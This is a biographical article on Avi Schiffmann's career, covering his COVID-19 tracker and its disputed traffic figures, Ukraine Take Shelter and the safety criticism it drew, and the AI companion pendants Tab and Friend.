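# Avi Schiffmann: career from the COVID-19 tracker to Friend

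## How did a high-school student build a COVID-19 tracker used by millions?

Avi Schiffmann (born October 26, 2002) is an American web developer and entrepreneur. At 17 he built nCoV2019.live, a website that gathered COVID-19 case counts from around the world. Later in 2020 he made two smaller sites, one about protests and one about the US presidential election. In March 2022, while he was a student at Harvard, he and Marco Burstein launched Ukraine Take Shelter, a website where people offered housing to refugees. He later founded Friend, which sells a pendant containing an AI companion. An AI companion uses a language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies, to provide conversation and company rather than do tasks.

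### Learning to code

Schiffmann says he began programming at about seven. He made his first website, a gallery of stick-figure animations, in third grade, according to The Star's *A US teen created a coronavirus tracking website* (2020). In middle school he moved on to the programming language Python and to making video games, some of which he sold, he recalled in ParentMap's *It Starts With You(th)*, an interview from about early 2021 sponsored by the Gates Foundation. In high school he made websites and phone apps and entered hackathons, which are coding competitions, winning his first.

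Schiffmann learned to code mostly from YouTube tutorials and from chat rooms where professional developers answered his questions. Most profiles call him self-taught, which seems broadly right, although iD Tech, which runs computing camps for children, lists him as a former camper. In a July 2022 oral-history interview (Washington State Jewish Historical Society, *Avi Schiffmann*, 2022), he called himself "a pretty terrible coder" and said he had failed three computer science courses.

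Before the tracker, Schiffmann made School Sports, a site for his school that collected the scores of every school in his county. It used web scraping, in which a program automatically reads figures from other websites. He said in Science World's *Programming in a Pandemic* that he used the same idea for the coronavirus site. But according to Atlanta Jewish Times' *Updated Every Minute, 17-Year-Old Whiz Kid’s Coronavirus Site Used By Millions*, he chose the coronavirus project mainly because it would let him learn scraping. Both accounts can be true if School Sports was recent and small.

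### The gap he saw, and when he saw it

In early 2020, English speakers had few good sources for current case numbers from China. In the Web Foundation's *Avi Schiffmann* (2021), a first-person account, Schiffmann wrote that government health pages loaded slowly, did not work on phones, and were in a language he couldn't read. He found that news articles were full of advertisements and usually out of date by the time he opened them. He wanted a single page with plain tables that anyone could read on a phone.

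Sources disagree about when Schiffmann started the tracker. The 2020 press release from the Webby Awards, an annual internet prize, gives the launch date as December 29, 2019, and several interviews from March 2020 put the start around Christmas. But GeekWire, the Seattle technology news site that first profiled him, reported that he started work in early January. In 2022 he told the Washington State Jewish Historical Society that he made the domain in early January, when there were 51 known cases. January looks more likely because it comes from the first profile and from his most specific recollection. His recollections are inconsistent, though, since he also told ParentMap that the idea came from a friend in China who was going into lockdown, and the Wuhan lockdown began only in late January.

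On either date, he was ahead of the best-known tracker, the Johns Hopkins University dashboard, which launched on January 22 (Koch, 2021, *Welcome to the revolution*). Other students had the same idea within weeks. *Computer Science Students Build Coronavirus Tracking Website* (Samarrai, 2020) described another student tracker on February 12.

### How the site worked

The site looked simple, and most of the work went on out of sight, in roughly four steps.

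1. Schiffmann chose sources for each place. For South Korea, he explained in Democracy Now!'s *Meet 17-Year-Old Avi Schiffmann Who Runs Coronavirus Tracking Website*, he used the government's health pages and also the news agency Yonhap, which sometimes had the numbers sooner. For China he used the health department of each province.
2. A scraper, a short program written for one source, visited the page, found the table and copied out the figures. Later in 2020 he told Science World that he had 247 scrapers covering about 250 websites.
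3. Another program organized the results into one set of figures by country and region. It also compared numbers across sources. He described this check only in outline, and Jewish Journal's *Jewish Teen Creates Coronavirus Website* quotes him saying that readers wrote in when a figure was wrong.
4. The server stored the merged figures, and a visitor's browser fetched that stored copy.

The site stayed fast because its scrapers ran in advance, so one round of 247 served every visitor. On March 6, 2020, Schiffmann said about 3,000 people were on the site at any moment, according to the Mercer Island Reporter's *Mercer Island teen creates viral website to track coronavirus* (2020). If each of them had set off all 247 scrapers, the server would have had to make about 740,000 requests to other websites before everyone saw a number.

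In early March the figures refreshed every ten minutes, and within days every minute. Schiffmann later told Science World that they refreshed "every few minutes", so the one-minute cycle may not have lasted. Visitors saw worldwide totals first, then tables they could sort by country, a map, and pages on symptoms and preparation. The count of recovered patients was a late addition. He told Democracy Now! that people had emailed to say the site was too negative, and he thought the number would give them some hope.

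Scrapers can fail when a web page changes, because they look for each number where it used to be. Suppose a health department publishes a table with deaths in the third column, and a scraper is written to find that table, go to a particular row and read the third cell. If the department adds a column, the scraper may read the wrong number without producing an error. If the department replaces the table with a PDF, there may be no cells to read, because a PDF mainly records where characters sit on a page. Schiffmann dealt with this constantly in February and March 2020, when departments would post a table one day and a PDF the next, and he had to write new scrapers for each format. He told ParentMap that he got up at 3 a.m. to make repairs before people on the West Coast woke and saw wrong figures.

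Schiffmann said that data from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea was hard to get and hard to trust. Better code could not make the data more reliable, because a scraper copies official figures even when they are undercounts.

Traffic caused problems, so he taught himself basic security in a week and put the site behind Cloudflare, a service that absorbs floods of junk requests meant to knock a website offline. By his own account, the site was held together with "Band-Aids and matchsticks", and by 2022 he had rewritten it about four times. It did become more stable, and in late 2020 he told GeekWire that he had added fail-safes, that the site mostly ran itself and that he had moved on to other work.

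### How many people used it

The site grew slowly at first, taking about a month to reach its first million visitors. Schiffmann recalled on the Webby Awards podcast *The Student Tracking Covid-19 with Avi Schiffmann* (2020) that he had around 30,000 users a day when nobody around him was wearing a mask. Then, by his account, he posted about the site on the neighborhood network Nextdoor in mid-February, someone tipped off a GeekWire reporter, and within a day of the article he was giving interviews to The Seattle Times and the Today show.

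The published figures after that are enormous and hard to reconcile, partly because reporters confused the units. A *visit* is one session on the site. A *visitor* is supposed to be one person, but counting software usually identifies only a browser or device, so someone who uses a phone and a laptop counts twice. *Daily users* are the visitors in one day, so adding up the daily figures counts a regular reader again every day. One person who checked the site three times a day throughout April would account for 90 visits and appear in 30 daily counts.

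Journalists used visitors, visits and views interchangeably. Ghermezian (2020), in *Jewish Teen Creates Website to Track Coronavirus Updates, Visited by Millions*, wrote on March 12 that 12 million people had visited the site, while the Jewish Journal reported 12 million visits. Yalcinkaya (2020), in *A 17-year-old is behind the world’s biggest online coronavirus tracker*, reported 40 million visits on March 19. A month later, The Star reported 40 million "views" in an article whose worldwide case count also dated from March. In June, Avetisyan (2020), in *COVID Tracking Site USAGM*, reported 30 million visits a day, where others had written visitors.

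The largest totals come from the spring. ScienceAlert's *17-year-old turned down $8 million to keep his viral coronavirus tracker ad-free*, a Business Insider interview from about May 2020, gives 700 million visitors in total and about 30 million a day. The same 30 million people returning every day would push the total past 700 million in 24 days, so it cannot show that 700 million different people, nearly a tenth of the world's population, had used the site.

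| Date of figure | Figure | Unit in the source | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2020 | More than 2 million in total | Unique visitors | GeekWire |
| March 6 | 2.5 million in 24 hours | Visitors | Mercer Island Reporter |
| By March 12 | 12 million in total | People, or visits | Ghermezian; Jewish Journal |
| March 13 | 35 million in total, 6.5 million in 24 hours | Visitors or users | Democracy Now! |
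| March 19 | More than 40 million in total | Visits | Yalcinkaya |
| About May | 700 million in total, 30 million a day | Visitors | ScienceAlert |
| May 19 | More than 100 million in total | Visitors | Webby Awards |
| May 2020, as told about early 2021 | More than 600 million in total | People | ParentMap |

The total can't have risen from 12 million to 35 million in a day if the site had 6.5 million visitors that day, so the 12 million figure was probably already several days old when Ghermezian used it. The two totals given for the Webby award in May differ sixfold. "More than 100 million" is technically true of 600 million but would be an odd way to describe it, and that figure may also have been old.

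When these articles give a source for a figure, they cite Schiffmann. He also supplied the figure of 36 million for the tracker's record day, which he told ParentMap was in late March or early April but told the Washington State Jewish Historical Society was in May. He told ParentMap that the total to date was somewhere between hundreds of millions and perhaps two billion, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody was counting closely.

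The tracker did have an audience, though the size of that audience is in doubt. Amy Goodman, the host of Democracy Now!, said on air that her staff checked the site every day before broadcasting. MIT Technology Review wrote that epidemiologists had used it to predict the spread of the disease, but the passage, reprinted in beSpacific's *Building the world’s best pandemic and protest trackers* (2020), names none of them. The claim that it was the world's biggest tracker is less certain, since on April 7 the journal Science called the Johns Hopkins tracker the most popular, in an article that also appears as Pulitzer Center's *Every Day Is a New Surprise* (2020).

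### The advertising offer, the prizes and the Webby

The best-known story about the site is that Schiffmann turned down $8 million to put advertising on it. The earliest record of the story is a Bloomberg video that the former basketball player Rex Chapman shared with his 648,000 Twitter followers on April 7, 2020 (GeekWire, 2020). Chapman described an offer to place ads, but the Business Insider interview describes a contract that would have paid Schiffmann $8 million to keep the site running. In that interview, he also estimated that he could have made more than $30 million by selling ads himself. Neither report names the bidder, so the story depends on his account.

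Schiffmann's reasons for refusing ads were more practical than retellings suggest. He said that he was 17, did not need the money and did not want to be a profiteer, but he also disliked the idea of a contract that obliged him to keep the site up or make changes he disagreed with. He knew that many visitors had slow connections, on which ads and trackers might make the page unusable. He took donations instead, from about 200 people by early March. He also valued the contacts he had made, and told Business Insider that if he started a company tomorrow, the investors he now knew would at least read his business plan.

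He also won a cash prize from Emergent Ventures, a program that the economist Tyler Cowen runs at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The prize was for work already done, though people sometimes call it a grant. Marginal Revolution's *$1 million plus in Emergent Ventures Prizes for coronavirus work* (2020) explicitly distinguishes the prizes from grants. Cowen argued in George Mason University's *Mason’s Tyler Cowen leads efforts to incentivize coronavirus response* (2020) that prizes make more sense than grants when nobody knows who will make the breakthrough. Schiffmann was among the first four winners in March 2020, alongside Neil Ferguson's modeling team at Imperial College, and received the award for "data gathering and presentation". Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures prize winners for coronavirus work* (2020) doesn't give the amount. The closest advertised category, for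 tracking or analysis of the virus on a blog or social media, carried a $100,000 prize, but Schiffmann may have received a different amount.

On May 19, 2020, the Webby Awards named Schiffmann Person of the Year. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, presented the award and credited the site with drawing attention to the virus before many officials did. Webby acceptance speeches are limited to five words, and his was "You can learn anything online." He also spoke that year at WIRED25, an event run by the technology magazine Wired. By then he had turned to elections.

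### Two smaller sites

The protest site, 2020Protests.com, came first. Schiffmann announced it on June 2, 2020, eight days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. Visitors picked a state and got a page of protest locations, curfews, National Guard deployments, petitions and places to donate, with local COVID-19 figures at the end. The site had no scrapers. According to Mercer Island Reporter's *Mercer Island teen, who went viral for his COVID-19 dashboard* (2020), 13 high-school students he had met online collected the information by hand while he did the programming; GeekWire counted 11 other people on the site's list. He hoped to automate the collection later.

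His site listing protest locations had about 100,000 visitors by June 3, and in 2022 he estimated its total audience at around 500,000. Some people objected that publishing the locations condoned violence. He replied that he just liked making places for people to find information and was not going to take sides.

The election site, Who to Vote, was a questionnaire. Visitors gave their view on an issue such as abortion or health care, then saw what Joe Biden and Donald Trump had each said they would do. Schiffmann told ParentMap that he made it because he had found it hard to know exactly what he was voting for. It got very little press. In the 2022 interview, he counted it as the third of his "internet activism" sites, his term for free websites that respond to a crisis or public event, and said no one had asked him about it before.

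## What did Ukraine Take Shelter achieve, and how safe was it?

Ukraine Take Shelter was riskier than Schiffmann's first three internet activism sites because it put strangers in touch. Refugees from the Russian invasion, which began on February 24, 2022, searched the offers of housing and contacted hosts themselves. The site received tens of thousands of offers within a month, and Schiffmann later said that more than 100,000 refugees had found housing through it. But for the first 19 days nobody checked who the hosts were, and people who worked with refugees warned that the site put refugees in danger.

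### From a protest to a website

Schiffmann was taking time off from Harvard and visiting San Diego when he went to a rally for Ukraine. He told Gizmodo that many of the Ukrainian speakers were about his age, which made the war feel close, and that he wanted to do more than hold up a sign. That night he tweeted that a site matching refugees with hosts in neighboring countries would be "a cool idea", and half an hour later that he was building it. Sources differ on whether the rally was on February 27 or 28, probably because he was posting around midnight.

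Schiffmann recruited Marco Burstein, an 18-year-old Harvard freshman from Los Angeles. Burstein had made WhatClass, an app that showed students which classes their friends were taking, and Schiffmann had contacted him about it the summer before. They worked over FaceTime from opposite coasts for about three days, with a break for Burstein to take a midterm. They did this on five hours of sleep, according to *These teens made a website matching Ukrainian refugees with people offering places*, a Washington Post story (Free, 2022).

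Ukraine Take Shelter almost certainly launched on Wednesday, March 2, the date of Schiffmann's tweet announcing it. GeekWire's *Seattle teen builds new website to aid Ukrainian refugees*, for which he spoke to a reporter on March 3, also puts the launch on Wednesday. The Washington Post and CNN both give March 3.

Word spread fast, partly because Schiffmann called reporters he knew from the COVID-19 tracker. He also worked with Chabad, a Jewish religious movement with centers across Europe, whose volunteers gave bus and taxi drivers QR codes that led to the site. More than 4,000 hosts signed up in the first week. Schiffmann told Gizmodo that the site had more than 60,000 listings by late March.

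### How it worked

According to The Forward's *Two Jewish Harvard freshmen launch ‘Ukraine Take Shelter’ to help refugees*, hosts filled in a short form that required only a city and contact details. They could also describe the space and nearby transportation, list the languages they spoke, and say whether they could take pets or people with disabilities.

Refugees typed in the nearest city and saw the closest offers first. They could filter the list by number of people, language or length of stay. Free wrote that someone fleeing Kyiv on March 9 would have found anything from a medical student's sofa in Lithuania to a nine-bedroom chalet in Romania. One host in Latvia had no room for people but offered to look after a dog. Clicking a button on a listing showed the host's phone number or email address, and refugees and hosts arranged everything else off the site, on WhatsApp or by phone.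 Hosts who had taken someone in were supposed to mark the listing as filled.

Schiffmann chose this design because he thought matching people by hand could not keep up. He had found refugees posting personal details in thousands of Facebook groups, and aid sites where people filled in a form and waited. He compared those forms to a "black box". In a July 2022 interview with the Washington State Jewish Historical Society, he said aid groups were doing amazing work but were already overwhelmed by 50,000 refugees, when there were 10 million.

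Schiffmann's case for a bulletin board is strongest for March 2022 and weaker for the months after. If a caseworker needed two hours to check an offer and pair it with a family, they could place 20 families a week. At that rate, 50 caseworkers would need roughly six months to place 25,000 families, the number Schiffmann later gave for his site. A government could manage that, but it would be much harder in the first weeks of the war, when more than 3.7 million people left Ukraine in about a month and few agencies had spare staff.

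Keeping conversations off the site also protected privacy. Schiffmann told The Forward that a hacker who broke into the site would find no messages between hosts and refugees. But the founders could not see those messages either, so they had no record of which refugees stayed with which hosts.

### The first 19 days

At launch, safety depended mostly on the refugees' own judgment. Listings carried warnings, and a guide suggested asking hosts for their full names, social media profiles, and a video call showing the room. Burstein described these precautions in an Associated Press story, which KSL published as *Students' website helping Ukraine refugees find housing*. Refugees could also report suspicious listings. An April 2022 analysis of housing platforms in The Conversation quoted the site's statement that "refugees are ultimately responsible for their own safety."

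When Schiffmann talked about security in those weeks, he often meant security against hackers. He told CNN reporter Alaa Elassar that the site could not be hacked and that nothing on it could reveal where refugees were (*‘I couldn’t sit there and do nothing’*). The critics were worried about the hosts, because a trafficker could post a listing and wait for a call without hacking the site.

In a Twitter thread on March 9, Kasia Chojecka, a lawyer and public affairs consultant in Warsaw who was hosting refugees herself, pointed out that nobody verified hosts' identities and that the location system was flawed. She later told Gizmodo that the site also did nothing to prepare hosts for living with traumatized people, and that it accepted offers from as far away as the United States. She asked who would pay for the ticket, and what would happen to a refugee in a foreign country if the host changed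 their mind. She said such things had already happened in this crisis and had led other organizations to add rules.

Chojecka said that Schiffmann ignored her concerns and that he and other commenters attacked her for raising them. He denied attacking her and said he could not control what others wrote. He said he had not acted because he had received tens of thousands of messages and none of the groups he worked with had raised the issue. He added that verification was on his list, but he "was doing 10,000 things at the same time". That is believable for someone running a site with one friend. It is also close to Chojecka's complaint that the project was too big from the start and had not coordinated with people on the ground. When Gizmodo asked why he had not joined an existing project, he said that some were not ready to scale or did not work properly yet.

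Just over a week after Chojecka's thread, Bill Fitzgerald, an American privacy researcher, made the same points on Twitter. Users retweeted his thread more than 3,000 times, and this time Schiffmann responded. He said he did not sleep until he had rebuilt the host sign-up. From March 21, hosts had to scan a passport, driver's license or other government ID through Stripe, a payments company that also sells identity checks. Fitzgerald thought it "more than a bit sexist" that people had listened to him and not to a better-informed woman who had made the same points first.

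Even with the new check, Gizmodo's reporters could still see hosts' phone numbers and email addresses after passing a single reCAPTCHA, a test to tell people from bots. Critics had also found listings that were really job ads for seamstresses or nurses, and others that specifically sought women and children. Schiffmann said that a future update would make refugees register and pass an identity check before they could see contact details. That would have protected hosts but slowed down refugees, some of whom may have fled without papers.

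### Why an identity check was not enough

An identity check shows only whether the person signing up holds a genuine document in the name they gave. A man with a valid license and no convictions would pass even if he offered young women a room and planned to demand sex instead of rent. He would probably pass a criminal record check too, since it can find only recorded offenses. Neither check covers the other people in the house or proves that the room exists, and The Conversation noted that some criminals get past both with forged documents.

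The ID check makes a host easier to find afterward, which may deter some people. But police can use the name only if someone knows which host the refugee went to. Nathaniel Raymond, a lecturer at Yale who co-leads its Humanitarian Research Lab, made this his main point. He welcomed the check but compared it to putting on a parachute after jumping out of the plane. He wanted checks on both hosts and refugees, and a record of where people went. He said it was impossible to reconstruct that record for those who had already used the site.

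Raymond thought Schiffmann and Burstein should pause the site at once and ask UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, for help. He said they should shut it down if it could not be connected to the systems that Polish and other local groups already ran. He thought some parts of a humanitarian response need speed, but that "slow is safe" when placing people in strangers' homes. The two students told the Associated Press that they were trying to arrange a meeting with UNHCR.

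Joung-ah Ghedini-Williams, UNHCR's head of global communications, told Gizmodo that predators may hide among helpers in any emergency, and that the risk was serious here because 90% of the refugees were women and children. She had no specific comment on Ukraine Take Shelter, one of many private projects that had appeared in those weeks.

The risk also existed elsewhere. Euronews (2022) described a British hosting group where a woman named Diana had to fend off trolls and potential traffickers. Ukraine Take Shelter may not have been more dangerous for a refugee whose alternative was a group like that. But Diana's group had matched about 50 families, and someone was watching who joined, which two people could not do in the same way for 60,000 listings.

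Other platforms showed that more checking was possible. The Conversation listed several, including Airbnb, Refugees at Home and Room for Refugees, that said they checked each offer before connecting a host with a refugee and kept a record of activity, though the article did not test these claims. Governments or experienced aid organizations had led or helped create the platforms.

Criticism continued after the ID checks began. The Harvard Crimson reported that experts were concerned about the lack of security measures at launch. In June, *New technology is producing mixed outcomes for Ukrainian refugees* (Kinchin, 2022) used the site as a prominent example of well-meant technology that could increase the risk of trafficking. Kinchin repeated one cybersecurity expert's description of it as a "Craigslist for paedophiles" and noted that it might have breached the GDPR, the European Union's privacy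 law. She cited no case of trafficking through the site and no ruling by a regulator. Gizmodo reported no trafficking case either, but there was no record of who stayed where, so one could easily have gone unnoticed.

By late March, Fitzgerald was more positive, telling Gizmodo that Schiffmann was now listening, many of the core problems were getting better, and the site was safer than a week earlier. Schiffmann and Burstein said they planned criminal and terrorist background checks with the United Nations, major aid groups and other housing platforms. It is unclear whether these checks ever started. In July, Schiffmann mentioned only "security tests" for hosts. According to Rights CoLab's undated case study, *Ukraine Take Shelter*, the platform could not validate hosts directly, though this may describe the site before March 21.

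### How many people found housing

Schiffmann's figures for the number of people housed rose steeply. The last figure in the table, 100,000, comes from slides on the World Bank's website by Internet Activism, the nonprofit he founded later in 2022. He also gave that figure to CNN in early 2023 (Elassar, in *How a group of digital activists are helping earthquake survivors in Turkey*). *People* magazine interviewed both founders in March 2022.

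| Date | Refugees housed, by the founders' account | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2022 | Not keeping track | The Forward |
| Second half of March | Hundreds, possibly thousands | People |
| Late March | More than 3,000 people | Gizmodo |
| July 25 | Over 25,000 families of about five | Washington State Jewish Historical Society |
| Early 2023 | 100,000 people | Elassar |
| Undated, probably 2023 | More than 100,000 people | Internet Activism |

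The July figure implies about 125,000 people, more than he claimed the following year. He may have rounded down, or assumed four people to a family instead of five. Going from 3,000 people in late March to 125,000 in late July would also mean housing about 1,000 people a day for four months. That is possible if the site had hundreds of thousands of listings by then, as he said, but he did not explain how he arrived at the number.

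Schiffmann could not have counted directly, because refugees did not register and they arranged their stays where the founders could not see. He and Burstein told People that they estimated the number from listings that hosts had taken down, apparently because the space was full.

That method can overcount or undercount. A host who offered room for five and removed the listing a week later may have taken in a family of three through the site, found guests through a Facebook group, or had second thoughts. These cases look the same in the data, and even in the first, the listing gives the number of people the host had room for, not the number who moved in. Other hosts may have taken people in and never updated their listings, so the estimate would miss those guests.

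Journalists did confirm individual cases. The Associated Press interviewed Rickard Mijatov, of Linköping, Sweden, as he sat next to Oksana Frantseva, who had moved into his home with her 18-year-old daughter and their cat. The BBC reported on a family of six who had been hiding in a basement in Kharkiv. They used the site to contact a British woman, and after they escaped to Hungary, she raised money to fly them to her country house in France. Schiffmann said Russian bombs destroyed their home in Ukraine three days after they arrived.

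Those two cases involved eight people. They show that the site worked for some refugees, but they can't be used to estimate how many it helped, because the reporters were looking for stories, not counting refugees. The Kharkiv case also shows how little the founders knew about how people were using the site. Schiffmann said he didn't know it was happening until a friend sent him the BBC article.

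Schiffmann's account of the Swedish case was also more dramatic than the Associated Press's. In July he described a man in Sweden, evidently Mijatov, who had waited weeks for three refugee agencies, then posted on the site and had a family arrive the next morning. According to the Associated Press, Mijatov and his wife had signed up at an embassy, Frantseva's message came the next morning, and she arrived five days later. That is still fast, but if Schiffmann misremembered five days as one, his totals need more support than his word. "Thousands" is a reasonable guess for the spring of 2022, but 100,000 remains unproven.

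The slides also list the cost of running the site as under $10,000. That is less than 10 cents per person if 100,000 people found housing, or at most a little over $3 if only 3,000 did. Either would be very cheap, but hosts paid for the housing, and the slides do not mention the unpaid work of the founders and their volunteers.

### What became of the site

Burstein left after about a month because he had too much schoolwork, and Schiffmann then ran the site mostly alone. Other student programmers, including Krish Shah and Adrian Gri, joined later, according to the University of Waterloo's *Students use tech skills to house earthquake victims* (2023).

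In February 2023 the same group launched TakeShelter.org for survivors of the earthquake in Turkey and Syria, with safeguards that addressed several of the earlier complaints. Hosts had to submit live photos of their ID and face for moderators to compare, and moderators regularly reviewed every listing. The group also worked with the Syrian Emergency Task Force, whose local staff could follow up if something went wrong. CNN's description of the checks did not mention criminal records.

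In August 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still included Ukraine Take Shelter among housing platforms in a text (reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2023). Refugees may or may not still have been using the site by then.

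## Why did he leave Harvard and turn from free websites to a start-up?

Schiffmann attended Harvard for one semester, in the fall of 2021. He was already living in San Diego days after Russia invaded Ukraine, before he had the idea for Ukraine Take Shelter, although profiles often say he dropped out to build the site. His move away from free websites took longer. In July 2022 he was planning a nonprofit and a permanent relief site. About six months later he began work on Tab, a pendant that listened to its owner's conversations and texted back advice.

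### One semester

By his own account, Schiffmann got into Harvard partly because of the COVID-19 tracker. He told Roytburg (2024) in a Fortune profile, *Meet the Harvard dropout who made an AI necklace*, that his high-school grade average was 1.6 out of 4 and that his Harvard interviewer was more addicted to the tracker than to Facebook. Grades that low would normally lead to rejection, but he also had a Webby Award, presented by Anthony Fauci.

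He also did what he called "a quick internship" at Massachusetts General Hospital, a Harvard teaching hospital, on brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine. He told the Washington State Jewish Historical Society that he was researching the user experience. Someone who presses a button by thinking doesn't feel it move, as they would with a physical button, so the designer has to find another way to show that the command went through.

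### When he left

In March 2022, reporters described Schiffmann as a student on leave. Miami Herald's *Students build website to help Ukrainian refugees find housing during Russia's invasion* reported that he was on a gap year and living in San Diego when he went to the rally that gave him the idea for the refugee site. CBS News' *Harvard Freshmen Create Website To Help Ukrainian Refugees Find Shelter* reported that he was taking a semester off. The Forward also reported a semester off, but wrote that he was using it to find housing for refugees, which makes it sound as if he took leave after the war began.

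Schiffmann almost certainly didn't leave Harvard because of Ukraine Take Shelter, his site for matching refugees with hosts. Harvard's spring term began in late January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, and he was on the other side of the country. He may have decided to stay away longer because of the site.

In July 2022 he told the Historical Society that he was "currently a student at Harvard". Later in the interview he said he was not in school but would go back eventually, and that he might move to Lisbon after the summer.

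According to two later accounts, he left to work on a project. Roytburg wrote that he attended for one semester until the war began, then dropped out to build the refugee site. The Harvard Independent, a student newspaper, wrote that he paused his studies to pursue Tab, which grew out of his trouble taking notes in college. He may well have had that trouble in 2021, but he did not start building Tab until about a year after he left.

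Judging by the dates, he apparently took a leave after one semester, said he would return, and never did. By December 2023, The Harvard Crimson was calling him a dropout in a headline.

### One site for every disaster

In July 2022, Schiffmann said the law firm Skadden, Arps was helping him set up a nonprofit called Internet Activism, named after his term for this kind of work. He wanted legal cover for his existing sites and an organization that others could sign agreements with. He said governments and large charities such as Save the Children wanted to work with him, but "a 19-year-old with a website" did not look very professional.

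The nonprofit would run one permanent site for any war, epidemic or natural disaster. People could offer a room, as on Ukraine Take Shelter, or their skills. An immigration lawyer might take cases for free, a therapist treat trauma, and someone else teach math or English. In Schiffmann's example, survivors of a volcanic eruption near Tonga who ended up in South Africa would open the site and find people there ready to house, feed, drive and tutor them.

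He thought the main advantage would be timing. Ukraine Take Shelter had to find its hosts after the invasion, while a permanent site could have hundreds of thousands of people signed up before a disaster began. It would also have time to check them, which Ukraine Take Shelter did not do for its first 19 days. But someone who offered a spare bedroom in 2022 might need it for a baby by 2025, so the site would have to keep asking people whether their offers still stood. The checks would also have to differ by type of help, since a lawyer needs a license valid where the client is, and a tutor may be alone with children.

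Schiffmann was confident that millions of people would use the site, though he admitted that nobody he told about it seemed as excited as he was. He also said he was burned out and "a bit lazy these days".

The nonprofit existed at least in name, since its slides are on the World Bank's website. It is unclear whether Skadden finished registering it. The general platform seems never to have appeared.

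The closest thing to it was TakeShelter, which Schiffmann and four other people built within 48 hours of the earthquake, according to Elassar. Despite its general name, it offered only housing, and as with the Ukrainian site, its builders had to find hosts after the need arose.

TakeShelter invited hosts from around the world, and that part of the model was harder to reuse. Ukrainians could enter the European Union without a visa, and within days of the invasion the EU gave them the right to live and work there. Turks and Syrians generally needed visas, so a family from Aleppo might have had no legal way to reach a free room in Berlin. Offers from hosts inside Turkey were probably far more useful.

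### From hacker houses to San Francisco

Roytburg reported that Schiffmann grew tired of the red tape and "constant solicitation" of nonprofit life, probably meaning having to ask for money. He had needed to raise little for Ukraine Take Shelter, which was cheap to run, but a nonprofit with employees has to pay salaries every month. Red tape can't be the whole explanation, though. He was already worn out in July 2022, when he said "there's only so many websites you can make" while still setting up the nonprofit.

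He was also living among people who were starting companies. He helped run and often stayed in hacker houses, shared homes where young programmers, many of them college dropouts, live while working on their own projects. He had stayed in houses in Denver, New York, Barcelona and Amsterdam, and said venture capitalists paid for all of them. The houses give investors a cheap way to meet founders before other investors do. Schiffmann said his friends were raising millions of dollars, and that he would probably get around to a start-up himself but was in no hurry.

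He then began a start-up, Tab, within about six months. In July 2024 he told GeekWire that he had begun it about a year and a half earlier, which puts the start around January 2023, shortly before the earthquakes. He was therefore probably working on both Tab and earthquake relief for at least a few weeks.

Schiffmann based the company in San Francisco because, he said, the money, founders and engineers were there. He found Seattle's investors "more reserved" and more interested in markets and numbers. In San Francisco, he raised money wearing a hoodie, with no business plan or pitch deck. He may not have settled there completely, since the Mercer Island Reporter's *Schiffmann brings always-listening AI companion to life* (2024) describes him staying with a friend in the city for a few days between trips.

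His free websites helped him raise the money, much as he had expected in 2020. He told GeekWire that his earlier projects were the only reason he could raise millions for "some ridiculous, unproven, AI hardware startup".

### How Tab worked

Schiffmann announced Tab on October 1, 2023, in a post reproduced by the newsletter Saturday Startup Stories (2023). He called it "the world's most personal wearable AI". Tab was a round plastic pendant with a small microphone that picked up the wearer's conversations throughout the day. According to Best of AI, a site that summarizes AI news, the pendant sent the sound to the wearer's phone, which uploaded it to remote servers. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model wrote replies to it, which arrived on the phone as messages.

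Schiffmann's main idea was that an AI gives better advice when it has more information about the situation. If you ask an ordinary chatbot for advice after an argument with your sister, you have to describe the argument, and you will probably leave out the worst thing you said. Tab would already have a transcript. Schiffmann saw the same weakness in therapy. In The Founders Newsletter's *Avi Schiffmann is replacing God*, he said that therapists hear what you say you do, "not what you actually do".

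Giving a model months of context is harder. Three hours of talk a day, at 150 words a minute, makes a daily transcript of 27,000 words. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, could take in roughly 96,000 words at once, so the transcripts would exceed that limit on the fourth day. To bring up something from last month, a product like Tab has to keep summaries, or search the old transcripts and give the model only the relevant parts.

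According to Best of AI, Schiffmann promised that the company would not store or share what the Tab pendant captured, and that users could turn it off. The promise about storage is hard to interpret, because a device that remembers conversations has to keep some record of them. He may have meant that the company would delete the audio, or that the record would stay on the user's phone. Neither would do much for people in the room who had not bought a Tab.

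He also told The Harvard Independent that there is "a lot of emotional nuance in how you say things", and the newspaper wrote that Tab captured it. That is doubtful if the model worked from a transcript, because it would not have the speaker's tone. It could only guess from the surrounding words whether "Fine, go without me" was generous or furious.

The Japan Times (2023) described a case where Tab seems to have worked well. Schiffmann wore the pendant while recording a podcast and afterward asked it how he had come across. Tab replied that he should be a better listener, because he had "abruptly changed the conversation topic" and would have seemed more thoughtful if he had acknowledged something the interviewer said. The advice was specific and useful, and perhaps more candid than a friend's would have been. But a podcast is an easy test, because anyone could transcribe the recording and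 paste it into a chatbot. Tab would have been most useful for conversations that nobody was otherwise recording, and those raise the hardest questions about consent.

### Orders and investors

Tab cost $600, about ten times as much as the $59 pendant announced by a rival company, Rewind. Sumability's *Harvard Dropout Invents Controversial AI Necklace That Listens to You*, a short summary of a news article, puts pre-orders at $100,000, or about 167 pendants at full price. Schiffmann told The Harvard Independent that the pre-order had sold out, and that buyers included people with severe ADHD, government officials with too many meetings, and gamers who wanted a "Player 2" to think with. Selling out a batch of that size shows that some people wanted the device, but it is weak evidence of how many others would pay $600 for one.

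The company had raised over $250,000 by early December 2023. Around January 2024 it raised $1.9 million at a valuation of nearly $20 million, according to Best of AI, which gave the investors roughly a tenth of the company. That valuation was about 200 times the company's reported pre-orders, and it did not plan to ship anything until the second half of 2024.

Those pendants seem never to have shipped as Tab. By July 2024 Schiffmann had turned the product into Friend and raised $2.5 million in total. The company was the same, and Domus' *The AI-powered Friend is one of the most depressing gadgets we've ever seen* (2024) gave its name as MyTab AI.

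### From assistant to companion

Schiffmann traces the change to a moment in a Tokyo hotel in early 2024. He was traveling alone with a Tab prototype, and his friends at home were asleep. He told the Mercer Island Reporter that he had wanted "a real companion to talk to and share this trip with". The design magazine Dezeen reported that he had also become disillusioned with productivity as the main purpose of AI. His post launching the new product began, "Friend is an expression of how lonely I've felt".

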